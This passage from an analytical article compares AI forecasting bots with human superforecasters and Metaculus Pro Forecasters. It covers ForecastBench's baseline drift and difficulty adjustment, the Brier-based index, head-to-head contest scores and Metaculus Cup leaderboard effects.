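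The complaint about the 2024 baseline is fair, but only a new round can settle which side the old baseline favours. The market score measures how far the superforecasters beat market prices in July 2024. It could overstate how well they would do today if prices have since become more accurate and so harder to beat, or understate it if superforecasters have improved by working with AI tools.

The institute had itself cautioned that the baseline was old, that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. In late November, Alexander was still citing the July post as evidence that AI equals or beats the best humans.

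### Comparing people who answered different questions

The superforecasters and the systems of 2026 have no questions in common, so ForecastBench has to estimate how hard each question was. Dataset questions have no market price to serve as a guide. For these, the institute fits a simple model to everybody's scores:

Brier score of forecaster i on question j = a_i + g_j + leftover

Here a_i measures how inaccurate the forecaster is and g_j how difficult the question is. Suppose X scores 0.10 on question 1 and 0.20 on question 2, while Y scores 0.16 on question 2 and 0.30 on question 3. X has the better average, 0.15 against 0.23. But Y beat X by 0.04 on question 2, the only one both answered, so under the model Y is the better forecaster by 0.04 and question 3 was hard.

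The method needs shared questions to connect the forecasters. The superforecasters share questions only with models from 2024, which share later questions with newer models, and so on up to 2026. The institute also excludes models from its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data, so connecting the superforecasters to the newest models takes several steps. Each step adds some error, which may be why the institute warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

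On market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. This is fair if a forecaster's lead over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but *The copier line* found that it isn't. When the market's score on a question was worse by 0.10, the average forecaster's was worse by only about 0.067. Forecasters therefore look better when they happen to get questions on which the market scores badly.

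The superforecasters' mix of questions was close to neutral, so correcting for it changes their lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. In the institute's simulations, rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier scores. The adjustment clearly helps, but a simulation can test only the problems its designers thought of.

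### Why the superforecasters' score fell

Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, even though they made no new forecasts and their lead over the market price stayed at 0.0173.

What changed was C, the market price's average Brier score, which ForecastBench adds before converting scores to its index. As harder questions resolved, C rose by 37%, from 0.0561 to 0.0769:

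April: 100 × (1 − √(0.0561 − 0.0173)) = 80.3

August: 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6

The table shows what the change did to other forecasters.

| Forecaster | Index in April | Index in August |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Anyone who exactly matched the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Best named AI | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The drift hides most of the AIs' progress. The best AI's index rose by less than a point, but the index values imply that the best AI in April was about 0.0025 worse than the market price, while Cassi in August was 0.0220 better. With April's value of C, Cassi would have scored 81.5. Comparing its actual 76.6 with the superforecasters' old 80.3 would wrongly suggest that the humans were well ahead.

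ForecastBench gives market and dataset questions equal weight, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count for as much as their 521 dataset questions. Their overall ranking therefore depends heavily on a few dozen events from 2024.

### Metaculus's bots against its professionals

Metaculus avoids these problems by giving AIs and humans the same questions at the same time. It chooses its human team of ten "Pro Forecasters" for their record on the site and for how clearly they explain their reasoning.

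In the spring 2026 contest, the Pros answered 99 of the bots' 297 scored questions. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes. Metaculus kept the Pros' forecasts private so the bots couldn't copy them, but a bot could still look up the price of a similar contract on a public market.

Metaculus ranked all 173 bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and put the top ten in the bot team. Because the contest with the Pros used different questions, a bot's luck in the ranking would not help it there. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, so the contest compared a consensus of AIs with a consensus of human experts.

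The score was Metaculus's head-to-head score, on which a negative number means that the Pros did better.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

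The summer interval is an estimate calculated from the two p-values Wilson reports, 0.935 for the gap and 0.784 for the change since spring.

The bots would score about −20 by giving 49% to outcomes that the Pros gave 60%, and about −1.25 by giving them 59%. For the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001, so the Pros were almost certainly better then. By spring 2026 the bots' score had improved by about four standard errors, which is also too much to plausibly be luck.

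The cause of the improvement is less clear. Bot makers had newer language models and had also become better at building systems around them. Metaculus runs a simple single-prompt bot for each of many models. The best of these came second among all bots in mid-2025 but only 18th in spring 2026. In a survey of bot makers, using GPT-5.4 was the feature most strongly correlated with a good score, but the correlation wasn't statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for testing 33 features.

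The 2026 results don't prove that the teams are equal. The spring interval fits inside a margin of five points but not three. An equivalence test would use the narrower 90% interval, which runs from about −4.3 to 1.8 and leads to the same conclusion. Five points is the difference between giving the right outcome a probability of 60% and 63%. That margin is wide, since the copier in the earlier example gained about 4.5 points just by correcting a biased market. Metaculus didn't set a margin beforehand, and it warns against reading the result as a tie.

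The summer result is weaker evidence of a tie than the other season's, even though its average gap is closer to zero. Its interval is much wider, and the 90% version (about −5.5 to 5.0) doesn't fit inside even the five-point margin.

The choice of measure also mattered in spring. The Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions, which two equally matched teams would produce less than 1% of the time, but their average score wasn't significantly better because many of the bots' wins were bigger. We would see this pattern if the Pros had put slightly more probability than the bots on likely outcomes, which wins often but loses more points when an unlikely outcome happens. The average score is the better guide, for the same reasons that win rates are easy to exploit.

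The bots' results also varied by question type. They scored −2.5 on yes/no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and 3.5 on numeric questions, where they had done badly a year earlier. The numeric lead could be luck, since there were only 27 such questions. If it is real, it may come partly from software being able to shape a probability curve precisely, while people have to draw one by hand.

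These contests compare teams, and a single bot does worse than a team of bots. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, compared with about −2 for most teams of two to ten bots. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually on the shared questions, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In summer, only four Pros finished above every bot, though Pros still took six of the top ten places. Luck decides some of the places when so many individuals are ranked.

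The Pros have finished ahead in all six contests. Good Judgment's reply to ForecastBench in July 2026 cited Metaculus as reporting that the Pros led every time "by a large margin." That was true of the results available then. Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reported the spring results in September, and they do not show a large margin.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a regular tournament in which bots and members of the public compete on one leaderboard. Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two humans with 621 and 588, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, says these are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

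The leaderboard ranks forecasters by total points, which favours anyone who answers every question and keeps the forecasts up to date. Bots can do this tedious work more easily than people with jobs. The ranking has no significance test, and the baseline is whoever happened to enter.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports results for Metaculus's own bots that show the effect of the baseline. The bot in the spring Cup, built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came 33rd out of 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group. Most of the people it beat in the full field had answered fewer questions.

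A high place in the Cup also doesn't show that a bot knows more than the crowd. Metaculus's community prediction has ranked in the top ten of the site's overall leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. A bot that copied the community prediction once it appeared would probably finish above most of the humans whose forecasts went into it.
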